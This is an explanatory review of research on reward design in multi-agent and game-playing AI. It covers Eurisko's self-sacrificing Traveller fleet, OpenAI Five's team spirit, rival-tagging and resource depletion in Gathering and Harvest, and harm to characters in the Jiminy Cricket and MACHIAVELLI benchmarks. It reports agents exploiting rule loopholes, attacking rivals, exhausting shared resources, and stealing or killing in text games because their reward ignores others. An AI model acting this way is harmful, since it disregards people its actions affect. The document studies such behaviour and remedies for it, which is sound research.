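Traveller players who have since searched the published rules found none that let a ship sink itself. Some suppose that the referees allowed it at the tournament, while others think the story is false. The design of the 1982 fleet might help settle this, but the blog *Note to Self* could not find it. The post also notes that there were three separate Traveller contests in 1981 and no play-off between their winners, so Lenat's claim that Eurisko became the top-ranked player in the United States is overstated.

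Lenat credited the 1981 victory about 60 percent to himself and 40 percent to Eurisko. He let the program run overnight, and each morning he deleted rules he thought wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. If Eurisko did propose that damaged ships should sink themselves, Lenat could have deleted the idea but kept it. Eurisko's fleet is therefore a reliable example of a design that won by accepting heavy losses, but Eurisko is a much less reliable example of a program that decided to destroy its own ships.

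### What a unit's death costs an agent

In modern reinforcement learning, the cost of losing a unit follows from the reward. Let V(s) be the total reward an agent expects from situation s onwards. If it sacrifices a unit, it receives the immediate reward r₁ and reaches situation s₁. If it keeps the unit, it receives r₀ and reaches s₀. The sacrifice pays if

r₁ + γV(s₁) > r₀ + γV(s₀).

When the agent receives 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, and discounting is negligible, V is its probability of winning. Suppose a commander has a 50 percent chance of winning if it keeps a scout at home, and a 56 percent chance if the scout finds the enemy and dies. Losing the scout lowers the chance of winning, but the information raises it by more, so an agent trained only to win will send the scout. As with trampling the farmer's crop, a penalty would change the decision only if it exceeded the gain,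 which here is 0.06.

A unit that no longer affects the result has no value to an agent rewarded only for winning. If 30 soldiers are certain to win a battle and the agent has 100, it is indifferent to whether the other 70 live. It is also indifferent to whether its soldiers live in a battle it is certain to lose. Some unnecessary deaths are therefore to be expected once a game is decided, and these would be incidental harm.

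Discounting can make the agent waste its own units, because it makes an early win worth more than a late one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.999, a certain win in 100 steps is worth about 0.90 and a certain win in 200 steps about 0.82. The agent will therefore choose the quicker win even if that means losing half its army when the slower win would lose no units.

### A separate price on dying

Designers can also penalize deaths directly. OpenAI did so with OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2. Two teams of five heroes fight, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the program beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019, then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against the public.

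The team wanted to maximise the probability of winning, but because a game involves about 20,000 decisions per hero, they used a shaped reward that also counted events such as characters dying and resources collected. They chose the amounts at the start of the project, based on their familiarity with Dota 2, and made only minor changes afterwards. The penalty for a hero's death therefore reflected experienced players' judgement of what helps agents learn to win, not an estimate of what a hero's life is worth.

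Berner and colleagues also subtracted the opposing team's reward from a team's own, so a death that takes a point from one team gives a point to the other. If each side loses a hero and nothing else changes, the two deductions cancel out, and the team as a whole has no reason to avoid such an exchange.

A separate copy of the same neural network controlled each hero, which raised the question of whose reward each copy should learn from. A hero that learns only from its own reward may refuse to die for its team. OpenAI Five used a setting called team spirit, written τ, to mix the two:

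rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Here ρᵢ is hero i's own reward, ρ̄ is the average reward of all five heroes, and rᵢ is the reward hero i learns from. At τ = 0 each hero learns only from its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five learn from the average.

Suppose a hero can hold off the enemy while its four teammates destroy a tower, but will die doing so. Using invented numbers that include expected later rewards, the hero loses 1 point and each teammate gains 0.5. If the hero retreats, everyone gets 0. The sacrifice gives the team a total of −1 + 4 × 0.5 = 1, an average of 0.2 per hero.

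At τ = 0, the hero receives −1 for staying and 0 for retreating, so it retreats. At τ = 1, it receives 0.2 for staying, so it stays and dies. Staying and retreating give the same reward when −(1 − τ) + 0.2τ = 0, which gives τ = 5/6.

In general, if a hero loses L points and its four teammates together gain S, dying pays for that hero when

S > L(5 − 4τ)/τ.

The teammates have to gain more than the hero loses at τ = 1, and more than six times as much at τ = 0.5. Changing τ changes how the reward is divided among the five heroes, but not its total. Raising τ therefore makes individual heroes more willing to die, even though the deduction for a death stays the same.

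This is sharing within a team that wins or loses together. Sharing reward between players with separate interests is a different problem.

OpenAI reported in 2018 that OpenAI Five gave its support heroes a lot of gold and experience early in the game. Human teams usually give most of the gold to a few other heroes, while support players get little and often die protecting them. This difference suggests that OpenAI Five did not treat its support heroes as expendable.

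This is weak evidence against the prediction that training a team to win will produce a class of expendable members. A hero's share of the gold doesn't measure how often it dies, and a hero with plenty of gold may still die for its teammates. The remark also concerns an early version of the program, and Berner and colleagues mention restrictions that could have affected how heroes divided roles even in the final version. Fixed scripts decided the order in which heroes bought items, and the program played with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

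### Rewards for winning alone

AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, learned by reinforcement mainly from whether it won or lost. One player commands a whole army, so the reward doesn't have to be divided among its units, and a unit's death matters only if it changes the chance of winning.

AlphaStar is nevertheless a poor test of what such a reward teaches, because DeepMind trained it to imitate recordings of human games before it began to learn from its own results. If AlphaStar sends a cheap unit to its death to see what the enemy is building, it may have copied the habit from people.

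Chess provides cleaner evidence. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned entirely from games against itself. Its reward depended only on the result, with no penalty for losing pieces, so it had to learn their value from their effect on results. In published games against the chess program Stockfish, it gave up pawns and sometimes more valuable pieces for positions that gave it an advantage many moves later.

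Human chess players do something similar with the traditional point values, which count a queen as nine pawns and a rook as five. These values are rough averages of how much each piece helps a player win. In a position where giving up the queen forces checkmate, giving it up is better than keeping it.

An agent can also sacrifice units to gain information. In Stratego, players can't see the ranks of each other's pieces until two pieces meet. DeepMind reported in 2022 that its Stratego program, DeepNash, gave up two high-ranking pieces in a game against a human expert and in return learned where the opponent's strongest pieces were. DeepNash was behind in material but won. This is a real case like the earlier example of the scout.

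These are all single games, chosen because they were striking. They show that programs trained to win can learn to sacrifice, but not how often the programs do so or whether they do so more readily than strong human players.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles released in 2019, would be a good place to measure such sacrifices. A separate agent controls each unit, and the team shares one reward. Researchers can set that reward to count only damage to the enemy, enemy deaths and victory, or to deduct for allied losses too.

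Suppose the team gets 10 points for each enemy it kills. A cautious plan kills four enemies and loses nobody, while a bold one kills five and loses two soldiers. If the reward ignores allied losses, the bold plan scores higher, 50 points to 40. If it deducts 10 points for each soldier lost, the bold plan scores 30 and the cautious plan is better. With a deduction of 5, the plans score the same.

Even when the reward ignores allied losses, agents have a reason to protect their soldiers, because a dead soldier does no more damage. That reason weakens as the battle nears its end and disappears when the last enemy falls. Researchers usually compare methods on this benchmark by the share of battles they win, so a win with one survivor counts the same as a win with no losses. Training the same agents with and without a deduction for allied losses, then counting survivors in the battles they won,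 would measure how much their sacrifices depend on the deduction.

### Are units only resources?

A program that gives up a pawn for a winning attack is playing well. On this view, a unit is a resource like fuel or ammunition, and the number of units lost measures how much of that resource the program used rather than how much harm it did. The fleet that came second in 1981 was similar to Eurisko's, though less extreme, so at least one other entrant had found that many smaller ships beat a few large ones.

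For the games themselves, this objection is right. Lenat wanted only for his fleet to win the tournament. Leike and colleagues would say that the reward function R and the hidden performance function R* were the same, so there was no specification problem. A penalty for lost ships would have made the fleet worse at winning.

The objection fails once the units stand for something the designer does value. If a navy searched for tactics in the same way, using a model that counted ships but not sailors, sinking its own damaged ships would look as attractive as it did in 1982. Lenat thought little of what Eurisko found would apply to real naval design, since most of it exploited details of the Traveller rules. That makes its particular tactics less worrying, but a model that omits sailors would still give no weight to their lives.

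People also sacrifice units, but they usually bring in values from outside the game. *How David Beats Goliath* quotes an interview in which Lenat says that the other entrants filled gaps in the rules with realistic answers, whereas Eurisko knew too little about the world to do so. A person who thinks of a warship as carrying a crew may never consider ordering it to fire on itself. Overlooking that tactic is a handicap in a tournament, but in a real war it might save lives that the written objective left out. Lenat is only guessing at the other entrants' reasons, though, and they may simply not have thought of the tactic.

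None of these programs provides evidence about how an agent would treat beings that can suffer. OpenAI Five could choose only moves in Dota 2, where no hero's death hurt anyone. Whether it sacrificed a hero depended on the reward for that hero, the reward for the rest of the team and the value of τ, and changing any of these could change the decision. A system that acts among people would have its own objective and training. Predicting how it would treat them would require knowing whether and how much their losses count in that objective, which can't be learned from how freely it gives up pawns.

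## Harming other players in social dilemmas

Losing a soldier weakens an agent's own army, but a rival's loss does not directly reduce the agent's reward, and may even help if the two compete for the same resources. Leibo and colleagues built the game Gathering to see when two agents, each rewarded only for the apples it collected, would learn to shoot each other.

### How the agents in Gathering learn

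A game lasts 1,000 steps. At each step, an agent can move in one of four directions on a grid, turn left or right, fire its beam or stand still. Collecting an apple earns 1 point, and the apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. Agents can also use the beam to knock a rival out of play for a fixed number of steps, which researchers call tagging.

Each agent learns by deep Q-learning. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total discounted reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as it can from then on. A neural network computes the estimate, and training adjusts it using the agent's experience:

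Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent received, s′ is the situation that followed, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor is γ, as before, and η sets the size of the adjustment.

A successful shot earns no immediate reward (r = 0). But if an agent collects more apples while its rival is away, it learns to assign high values to situations without the rival, and the formula passes part of that value back to the shot that led to them. The formula does not include the rival's points. Each agent treats the other as part of the environment and does not reason about what the other is learning.

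### What made the agents shoot more

Leibo and colleagues measured aggression as the number of times agents fired divided by the time both were in play. They trained agents for 40 million steps in versions of the game that differed in how fast apples grew and how long time-outs lasted. Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when time-outs were long.

Whether an agent gains by shooting a rival depends on how long the rival is out and how scarce apples are. In an invented example, an agent misses 2 apples while it chases and aims, then collects an extra 0.1 apples per step while the rival is out. A 10-step time-out gives it 1 extra apple, for a net loss of 1, while a 50-step time-out gives it 5, for a net gain of 3. If apples are so plentiful that the agent collects no more with the rival gone, shooting is a net loss however long the time-out lasts.

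With that exception, agents that gave more weight to future reward also shot more, because a shot brings reward only later. In the field game, giving more weight to future reward protected the crop, because the farmer could fence off the goal. A rival in Gathering can retaliate too, by shooting back, but not while it is out of the game.

Agents with larger neural networks fired more at every level of scarcity that Leibo and colleagues tried. Giving agents a larger store of past experience to learn from made them fire less. Leibo and colleagues suggest that extra experience of the other agent helps more with dodging than with aiming.

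### Whether shooting a rival is only competition

In Gathering, both players can benefit if neither tags the other, so the game is not zero-sum. Tagging a rival is therefore more of a harm than capturing a pawn in chess, which is just part of competing.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player therefore always scores more by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Yet if both defect, each gets 1 when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

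To find out which description fits, Leibo and colleagues took peaceful agents, trained where apples were plentiful and time-outs short, and aggressive ones, trained where apples were scarce and time-outs long. They paired them in every combination and averaged the points. They counted a setting as a social dilemma if it met four conditions:

- Two peaceful agents do better than two aggressive ones.
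- A peaceful agent does better with a peaceful partner than with an aggressive one.
- Two peaceful agents collect more in total than a peaceful and an aggressive agent together.
- An agent gains by being aggressive towards a peaceful partner (greed), or towards an aggressive one (fear), or both.

Most of the settings that met these conditions were prisoner's dilemmas, with both greed and fear. An agent gained by shooting, but when both agents shot, each ended up with fewer apples than if neither had. Fear arose because two aggressive agents tend to tag each other in turn, which gives each some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets that time.

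So tagging is a form of competition in which both players can lose. This isn't true of every version of Gathering, because some settings didn't meet the conditions for a social dilemma. The test also has a weakness, because the peaceful agents were trained where apples were plentiful. When apples are scarce, they may differ from the aggressive agents in other ways besides how often they tag.

### Wolfpack and the effect of capability

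In Wolfpack, the paper's other game, two agents play wolves that chase a third player, the prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, and the reward is larger if both wolves are nearby. The larger reward reflects the idea that two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers better than one can.

As the bonus for a joint capture and the distance that counted as nearby increased, the wolves made more of their captures together. They did so in two ways. Some found each other first and then hunted as a pair, while others found the prey and waited for their partner. Leibo and colleagues varied the agents in Wolfpack as they had in Gathering:

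| Change to the agents | Effect in Gathering | Effect in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | More shooting | More joint captures |
| More weight on future reward | More shooting | More lone captures |
| Larger store of experience | Less shooting | More joint captures |

Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to which behavior is harder to learn in each game. In Gathering, it is shooting the rival. In Wolfpack, it is coordinating with a partner, since hunting alone is easier.

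In both games the harder policy could also earn more, so greater capability improved whichever behaviour the reward favoured. How a more capable agent treats others therefore depends on what that treatment earns, and it is not more considerate or more hostile in general. The evidence for this is narrow, because the networks were tiny by current standards, with two layers of 32 units each by default. The policy that could earn more was also the harder one, so the experiments can't separate the effect of reward from the effect of difficulty.

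When wolves cooperate in Wolfpack, they harm the prey. Catching it is the aim of the game, and neither wolf's reward includes the prey's loss. A wolf that hunts alone deprives its partner of a share, but this is a smaller harm than the prey suffers when it is caught.

### Using up what everyone needs

Agents can also harm each other by exhausting a resource they share. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) places twelve self-interested learners in an orchard, in a game that later papers call Harvest. Apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby. The chance that an empty spot regrows an apple on a given step is zero if there are no apples within two squares, 1 percent if there are one or two, 5 percent if there are three or four, and 10 percent if there are more. If the agents take every apple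 in a patch, none grow back there until the game restarts.

Suppose taking one of the last apples in a patch prevents 3 from growing later, and all players share future apples equally. A lone player would gain 1 apple and lose 3 by taking it, so it leaves the apple. If there are five players, the one who takes the apple gains 1 and loses only 3/5, so it takes the apple. The other four lose 12/5 between them, but that loss doesn't lower the taker's reward.

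At first the twelve agents wandered at random and collected plenty of apples. By about the 900th game they had learned to harvest efficiently, and the orchard began to collapse. At the worst point they stripped it about halfway through each game and were all worse off, collecting less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

Yields began to recover around the 1,500th game because the agents learned to tag each other. A tagged agent sat out for 25 steps, so fewer agents were picking at any one time and the apples had time to grow back. Total yields eventually rose slightly above their original level. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the tagging beam, the agents often exhausted the orchard before the end of the game. *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes the resource's survival to the exclusion of competitors rather than voluntary restraint.

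Tagging rivals therefore helped the group, which makes Harvest an awkward example of harm. But the agents tagged more than was best for the group. Late in training, an agent always did better by tagging, whatever the others did, yet the group collected most when seven of the twelve refrained. The benefits could also be very unequal. When only one agent had a beam, it took over a territory, kept the others out and harvested it sustainably, while the others ruined the rest of the orchard. On maps where walled areas had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard one could take most of the apples for a long time.

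As the five-player example suggests, the number of players matters. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained agents in Harvest while adding players one by one. A single agent had the highest total. Groups of two to four kept the orchard alive in all five training runs, but with five to seven players the harvest collapsed.

In Cleanup, agents harm each other by neglecting a shared river. Apples grow in a separate field only if the river is clean enough, and waste keeps building up in it. Cleaning earns no reward, so each agent would do best to pick apples while the others clean. Each game starts with too much waste for any apples to grow, and none will until an agent removes some of it.

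*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives more recent results from nine such environments. In its open version of Harvest, agents trained on their own reward had an average return of 67, against 420 for agents trained on the group's total. In Cleanup, the figures were 0 and 970. Across three versions of Harvest, agents trained on their own reward left one or two apples on the map, while those trained on the group's total left about 18 to 24.

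Guo and colleagues also mixed agents from the two kinds of training. In the open orchard, one selfish agent was enough to severely reduce everyone's returns, because it took the last apple in a patch. In Cleanup, agents failed because at least three had to clean before apples would grow, so an agent that started cleaning alone would have gained nothing for itself or anyone else.

The selfish score of 0 in Cleanup may partly reflect a failure to discover cleaning. Willis and colleagues started from an agent that had already learned to clean and harvest on its own. In their recording of a selfish group, three agents cleaned at the start, left as soon as apples appeared and went back only when the apples stopped growing. Such agents neglect the river only partly, because they need the apples too. The problem also occurs without this kind of training. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in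 *OpenSocialJax* that every team of language models they tested eventually exhausted a Harvest-like orchard.

### Making inequality costly

One remedy is to lower an agent's reward when its results differ from other players'. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula that economists use for people who dislike unequal outcomes. With N players, player i learns from

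Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where rᵢ is the player's own reward and the sums run over all the other players j. The α term is a penalty for having less than others, roughly a model of envy. The β term is a penalty for having more, roughly a model of guilt. Because players in a video game score at different moments, Hughes and colleagues replaced the rewards inside the sums with running totals in which older points fade.

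Groups of five agents played Cleanup and Harvest with a beam that imposed fines. Each successful fine took 50 points from the target and 1 from the shooter. In Cleanup, the group's total reward rose when agents felt guilt, a penalty for earning more than others, and two of the five regularly cleaned large amounts of waste. Cleaning gave the others more apples, so a guilty agent that was ahead could clean to reduce its penalty. Envy, a penalty for earning less than others, did not help in Cleanup.

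In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but envy helped a lot, even when only one agent in five was envious. The envious agent fined those that took too many apples, and they learned to take fewer.

The formula shows why an envious agent would give up a point to fine another player. Suppose one player has 10 points and the other four have 2 each, with α = 5 and β = 0.05, the values that gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results. For a player with 2 points, the envy penalty is 5/4 × 8 = 10, so U = −8. If it fines the leader, it drops to 1 point and the leader drops to −40. It is then 1 point behind each of three players and 41 points ahead of the former leader, so U rises to about −3.3. Without the α and β terms, the fine would have lowered U from 2 to 1.

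Envy gives an agent a reason to hurt someone who is ahead, whether or not that does any good. Hughes and colleagues showed this in a small side experiment with two players in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer player could press a button that removed the richer player's remaining apples. Envious agents pressed it, while selfish agents, who had nothing to gain from it, did not. Even in Harvest, where envy preserved the orchard, the fines destroyed much of the value of the extra apples.

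In both games, the guilt or envy signal stopped helping when Hughes and colleagues delayed it. The damage from overharvesting is hard to learn from because it comes long after the act, whereas a difference in points appears at once. Selfish players could also exploit guilt, so most of the group needed to have it.

The formula also has no term for a loss that everyone shares. If all five players strip the orchard and end up with equally little, both penalties are zero. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) describes much the same outcome in Harvest. Rewards were close to equal under every method tested, but inequity-averse agents used up nearly all the apples, as selfish agents did, while agents with a preference for both altruism and fairness did not.

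In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues also tested the difference between equality and welfare. They gave each agent a target for how its reward should compare with the average of the others', and penalized it for missing the target. Agents in the open orchard had a return of 68 when the target was equality, 80 when it was purely individualistic, and 255 when it was purely altruistic. Some altruistic agents lowered the total by leaving apples for others.

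In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, guilt can remove the temptation to exploit a cooperator. Defecting against a cooperator is worth 5 − 5β, where β is the weight on guilt, and cooperating is worth 3, so defecting is no better once β reaches 0.4. But against a defector, cooperating is worth 0 − 5α, where α is the weight on envy, and defecting is worth 1. Defecting is therefore better however strong envy or guilt is, and mutual defection remains stable. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that inequity aversion needs careful tuning and failed to produce cooperation in both versions of the prisoner's dilemma tested.

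Altmann and colleagues have agents exchange the differences between their rewards instead. In the simplest case, a player who keeps exploiting another hands over the whole difference, so a lone defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 5. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does. The method needs no retuning when all the payoffs grow or shrink together. However, they do not guarantee that learning agents will settle on cooperation.

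### Sharing rewards

The more direct remedy is to give each agent a share of the others' reward, so that hurting them lowers its own. OpenAI Five's team spirit did this within a team. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, apply it to players with separate interests. Each of n players keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so player i ends up with

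rᵢ′ = s rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × Σ rⱼ

In a game with n players, let s be the share of its own reward that each player keeps. Each player is selfish when s = 1, and receives an equal part of the group's total when s = 1/n. The self-interest level of a game is defined as the largest s at which cooperation is still the best choice for each player, whatever the others do.

For the prisoner's dilemma above, the calculation is short. If the other player cooperates, cooperating gives 3s + 3(1 − s) = 3, and defecting gives 5s + 0 = 5s. Cooperation is at least as good when

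3 ≥ 5s, or s ≤ 0.6.

If the other player defects, cooperating gives 0 + 5(1 − s), because the cooperator receives part of the defector's 5. Defecting gives 1. Cooperation is at least as good when

5(1 − s) ≥ 1, or s ≤ 0.8.

Both conditions hold when s is at most 0.6, so the self-interest level is 0.6. Each player can keep 60 percent of its payoff if the other 40 percent goes to its opponent. At exactly 0.6, a player facing a cooperator is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and any smaller share makes cooperation strictly better. Between 0.6 and 0.8, a player should cooperate with a defector but defect against a cooperator, so in the stable outcome one player exploits the other.

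A game's self-interest level is the largest share of their own rewards that players can keep, dividing the rest among the others, while still having an incentive to do what is best for the group. A lower level means the game tempts players more strongly to harm each other. In one example, reducing the temptation payoff, which a player gets for defecting against a cooperator, from 5 to 4 raises the level to 0.75. In a game with n players, the level is never below 1/n, because players who share all rewards equally all want the largest total.

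Who receives the shared reward can also matter. Willis and colleagues describe a game in which three players sit in a circle. Defecting earns a player 1, and cooperating gives 3 to the next player. If players split what they give up equally between the other two, each can keep at most 60 percent of its reward for cooperating to earn it as much as defecting. If each instead gives its whole contribution to the player whose choice affects it, it can keep 75 percent. A player then gets 0.75 either way, by keeping 75 percent of the 1 from defecting or receiving a quarter of the 3 from cooperating.

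Harvest and Cleanup are too complicated to solve directly, so Willis and colleagues (2025) estimated their self-interest levels by training agents. They started with seven selfish agents and lowered s, the share of its own reward each agent keeps, in stages until the group's total stopped improving significantly. In Harvest, the average total was 208 apples at s = 0.46, 295 at 0.33 and 540 at 0.29, with no significant improvement below that. They estimated the self-interest level to be between 0.29 and 0.33 for Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Cleanup. At 0.29, an agent gains about two and a half times as much from its own apple as from another agent's. In Cleanup, one agent spent all its time cleaning, picked no apples, and got its entire reward from its share of the others' harvest.

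Guo and colleagues ran a similar test in SocialJax. The left-hand column shows how much another player's point is worth to an agent if its own point is worth 1:

| Weight on another player's point | Return in open Harvest | Return in Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 1,260 |
| 0.5 | 283 | 1,780 |
| 0.75 | 393 | 1,310 |
| 1 | 420 | 970 |

A weight of 0.25 has almost no effect in Harvest, much as a penalty of 3 had none in the field game, but it is enough to get agents to clean the river in Cleanup. Sharing all rewards works less well in Cleanup than sharing half, perhaps because an agent whose reward depends mostly on about six others can't easily tell which of its own actions helped, and can benefit from their work without doing any itself.

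Willis and colleagues' estimates, converted to the same scale, are a weight of about 0.4 for Harvest and 0.5 for Cleanup. The two sets of experiments agree on Cleanup, but in Harvest the SocialJax agents needed a weight of 1 to come within 5 percent of the best return. The two studies used different orchards and training methods, so a self-interest level measured in one version of a game may not be safe to use in another.

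Sharing rewards slightly lowered the total reward in another game that Willis and colleagues tested, in which agents eat mushrooms that benefit either themselves or the group. Eating the mushrooms that benefit the group was in each agent's own long-term interest, because those mushrooms then became more common. Selfish agents trained from scratch in the full group failed to learn this, which made them look as if they were putting themselves ahead of the group. Agents that began alone and gained companions one at a time did learn it.

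Inequity aversion and reward sharing require access to the other players' rewards, which may be private. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) investigates whether agents can cooperate without seeing them. In one of its test games, an escape room, an agent loses 1 point for pulling a lever. If at least half the agents pull it at the same time, the door opens and each agent waiting at the door gets 10 points. Five agents could earn a total of 17 points if three pulled the lever and two left, but selfish learners earn nothing because pulling the lever only benefits other agents.

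Sharing rewards also protects only the agents that take part. Seven agents that split every apple equally would still strip an orchard that an eighth agent outside the group depends on, if they gained by it. A scripted shopkeeper has no reward to share, so someone has to decide separately what counts as a loss to him and how much to penalize the agent for it.

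## Harming characters in story games

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, decided what counts as harm to the characters in 25 text adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s. The player reads a description of a scene and types a short command, and the game describes what happens next. Players earn points by solving puzzles and advancing the story. Hendrycks and colleagues named the resulting set of test games Jiminy Cricket, after the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience.

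### Labels in the source code

A group of students learned the games' programming language, read more than 400,000 lines of code over six months and marked every line where something morally significant happens. Because the labels are in the code, the game can flag harm from any command an agent tries, including one no human player has thought of.

Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and its degree of seriousness, from 1 to 3. Killing or torturing a person has degree 3. Theft, injury and killing an animal have degree 2, while trespassing, lying and rudeness have degree 1. A failed attempt counts one degree lower, but never below 1. Labelling an act as bad means only that something about it is bad, even if other considerations might outweigh that, so a killing in self-defence would still count as 3. An agent's harm score is the sum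 of the degrees of all the bad things it does to others during a playthrough.

For each game, expert players wrote a walkthrough that reaches the maximum score quickly. Of the actions that earned points in these walkthroughs, 17.2 percent were labeled immoral. One game rewards the player for killing a lizard in a gruesome way. Elsewhere, the player earns no points for helping an old man and loses none for blowing pepper into a butler's face.

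The lizard's death is the most direct kind of instrumental harm, because the author attached points to it, but the score gives the agent no reason to commit or avoid the act involving the pepper. The 17.2 percent figure means that an agent that learned to collect every point by the expert's route would learn some cruelty as well as how to solve the puzzles. It doesn't prove that the games favour harm, which would require comparing it with the share of immoral acts among actions that earn no points.

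### Harm per playthrough and harm per percent of progress

Hendrycks and colleagues tested an existing agent called CALM, in which a small language model proposes commands and a network trained by Q-learning, the method used in Gathering, chooses among them. They compared it with a random agent, which chose from the same proposals using a network with random weights. Playthroughs lasted at most 100 commands. Because agents tend to get stuck early, playthroughs started at the beginning of each game and at 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the way through its walkthrough. Progress is the share of the remaining points that the agent earned.

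| | Random agent | Trained agent | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm per playthrough | 2.75 | 3.13 | 14.12 |
| Progress | 0.88% | 3.68% | 100% |
| Harm per percent of progress | 3.12 | 0.85 | 0.14 |

The expert does the most harm to characters per playthrough but the least per percent of progress. Its walkthrough runs to the end of the game, through every scene that calls for a theft or a killing, while the trained agent stops after earning less than 4 percent of the available points.

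The second measure's weakness is that it depends heavily on skill. The random agent's 3.12 mostly reflects how badly it plays, and an agent that makes no progress has no meaningful ratio. The ratio also depends on when play stops. CALM earned most of its points early in each playthrough but kept doing harm at a nearly constant rate, so stopping it sooner would have improved its ratio.

Neither measure shows whether the harm was necessary, but individual games give some evidence. In the detective game Deadline, the walkthrough reaches the maximum score without harming anyone. The trained agent did 4.52 points of harm while earning 1.55 percent of the score, so none of that harm was necessary. In Zork II, the walkthrough has 37.6 points of harm, the most of any game, and the trained agent only 1.86. But the agent had completed only 2.5 percent of the remaining game, so its lower figure doesn't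 mean it was kinder than the expert.

The trained agent did about 14 percent more harm than the random one while making four times as much progress. Without two games, Starcross and Moonmist, it would have done less harm overall than the random agent, and it did less harm in nine of the 25 games. This is roughly what we would expect if the agent were indifferent to harming characters. Training on points made CALM a little better at puzzles but hardly changed how it treated the characters, for better or worse.

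### Marking down harmful actions

To reduce the harm, Hendrycks and colleagues used policy shaping, which changes the agent's choice among actions directly. It replaces Q(s, a), the total reward the agent expects from action a in situation s, with

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ if a classifier flags the action as harmful, and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) otherwise.

Suppose an agent values stealing a key at 3 and asking for it at 2. Hendrycks and colleagues subtracted a penalty, λ = 10, from the value of any action their classifier flagged. If the classifier flags only stealing, the value of stealing drops to −7 and the agent asks. Rewards in these experiments are small enough that this penalty effectively bans flagged actions. But if the classifier flags every available action, all their values drop by 10 and the agent takes the one it valued most before the penalty.

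The classifier was a language model trained on a separate collection of everyday moral judgments. It took each proposed command as a sentence beginning with "I" and scored how immoral it was. Commands that scored above a fixed threshold counted as harmful. The classifier's input didn't include the scene, so it couldn't distinguish taking a lamp from one's own house from taking one from a neighbour's. It was right 63.4 percent of the time on a set of difficult moral questions.

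Hendrycks and colleagues also tried putting the penalty in the reward, by deducting 0.5 points for each immoral action. They ran both methods with the classifier and then with the true labels from the source code:

| Method | Harm per playthrough | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward penalty, classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Policy shaping, classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Reward penalty, true labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
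| Policy shaping, true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

In the figures Hendrycks and colleagues report, policy shaping with the classifier cut harm per playthrough by 39 percent, from 3.13 to 1.90, and lowered it in 22 of the 25 games. Their text overstates both results, claiming a 64 percent cut and less harm in 23 games.

The result with true labels best shows how much of the harm was necessary. Using those labels removed 96 percent of the harm, while progress fell by only about 4 percent of its original level. CALM could therefore have earned almost the same score without nearly all of the harm it did to characters. This conclusion covers only the short stretches of each game that CALM could manage. Over whole games, the expert had to do more harm than that, and a strict ban would forbid killing the lizard, which earns points.

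Policy shaping outperformed the reward penalty, but it also used a much larger deduction. Its deduction of 10 outweighs almost anything the agent could gain by doing harm, while the reward penalty of 0.5 may not. The agent also has to do harm, probably several times, before it learns that a reward penalty exists. Policy shaping with the classifier reduced harm from the start of training, which matters if the training itself can hurt someone. The advantage of a reward penalty is that it can respond to what actually happened, such as a village flooding after the agent pulls a lever, even when the command sounds innocent.

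### Agents that choose from a list

An agent that completes under 4 percent of a game provides little evidence about what a high score requires. MACHIAVELLI, a later benchmark that Pan and colleagues released in 2023, makes progress easier by giving the player a list of actions in each scene. It contains 134 games by professional writers, with more than 572,000 scenes. Its labels cover acts such as killing, stealing and deception, as well as gains in power and losses to other characters' well-being.

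Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, used Q-learning to train a separate agent on each of ten MACHIAVELLI games, with only the game's own reward. They then trained a second set of agents with what Pan and colleagues call an artificial conscience, which shapes the agent's policy during training using classifiers for immoral acts, harm to others' well-being and power-seeking.

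Points in the following table are percentages of the maximum. The other columns are scaled so that random play equals 100. The well-being column counts the scenes in which the agent left others worse off, regardless of how much worse.

| Agent | Points | Harm to others' well-being | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
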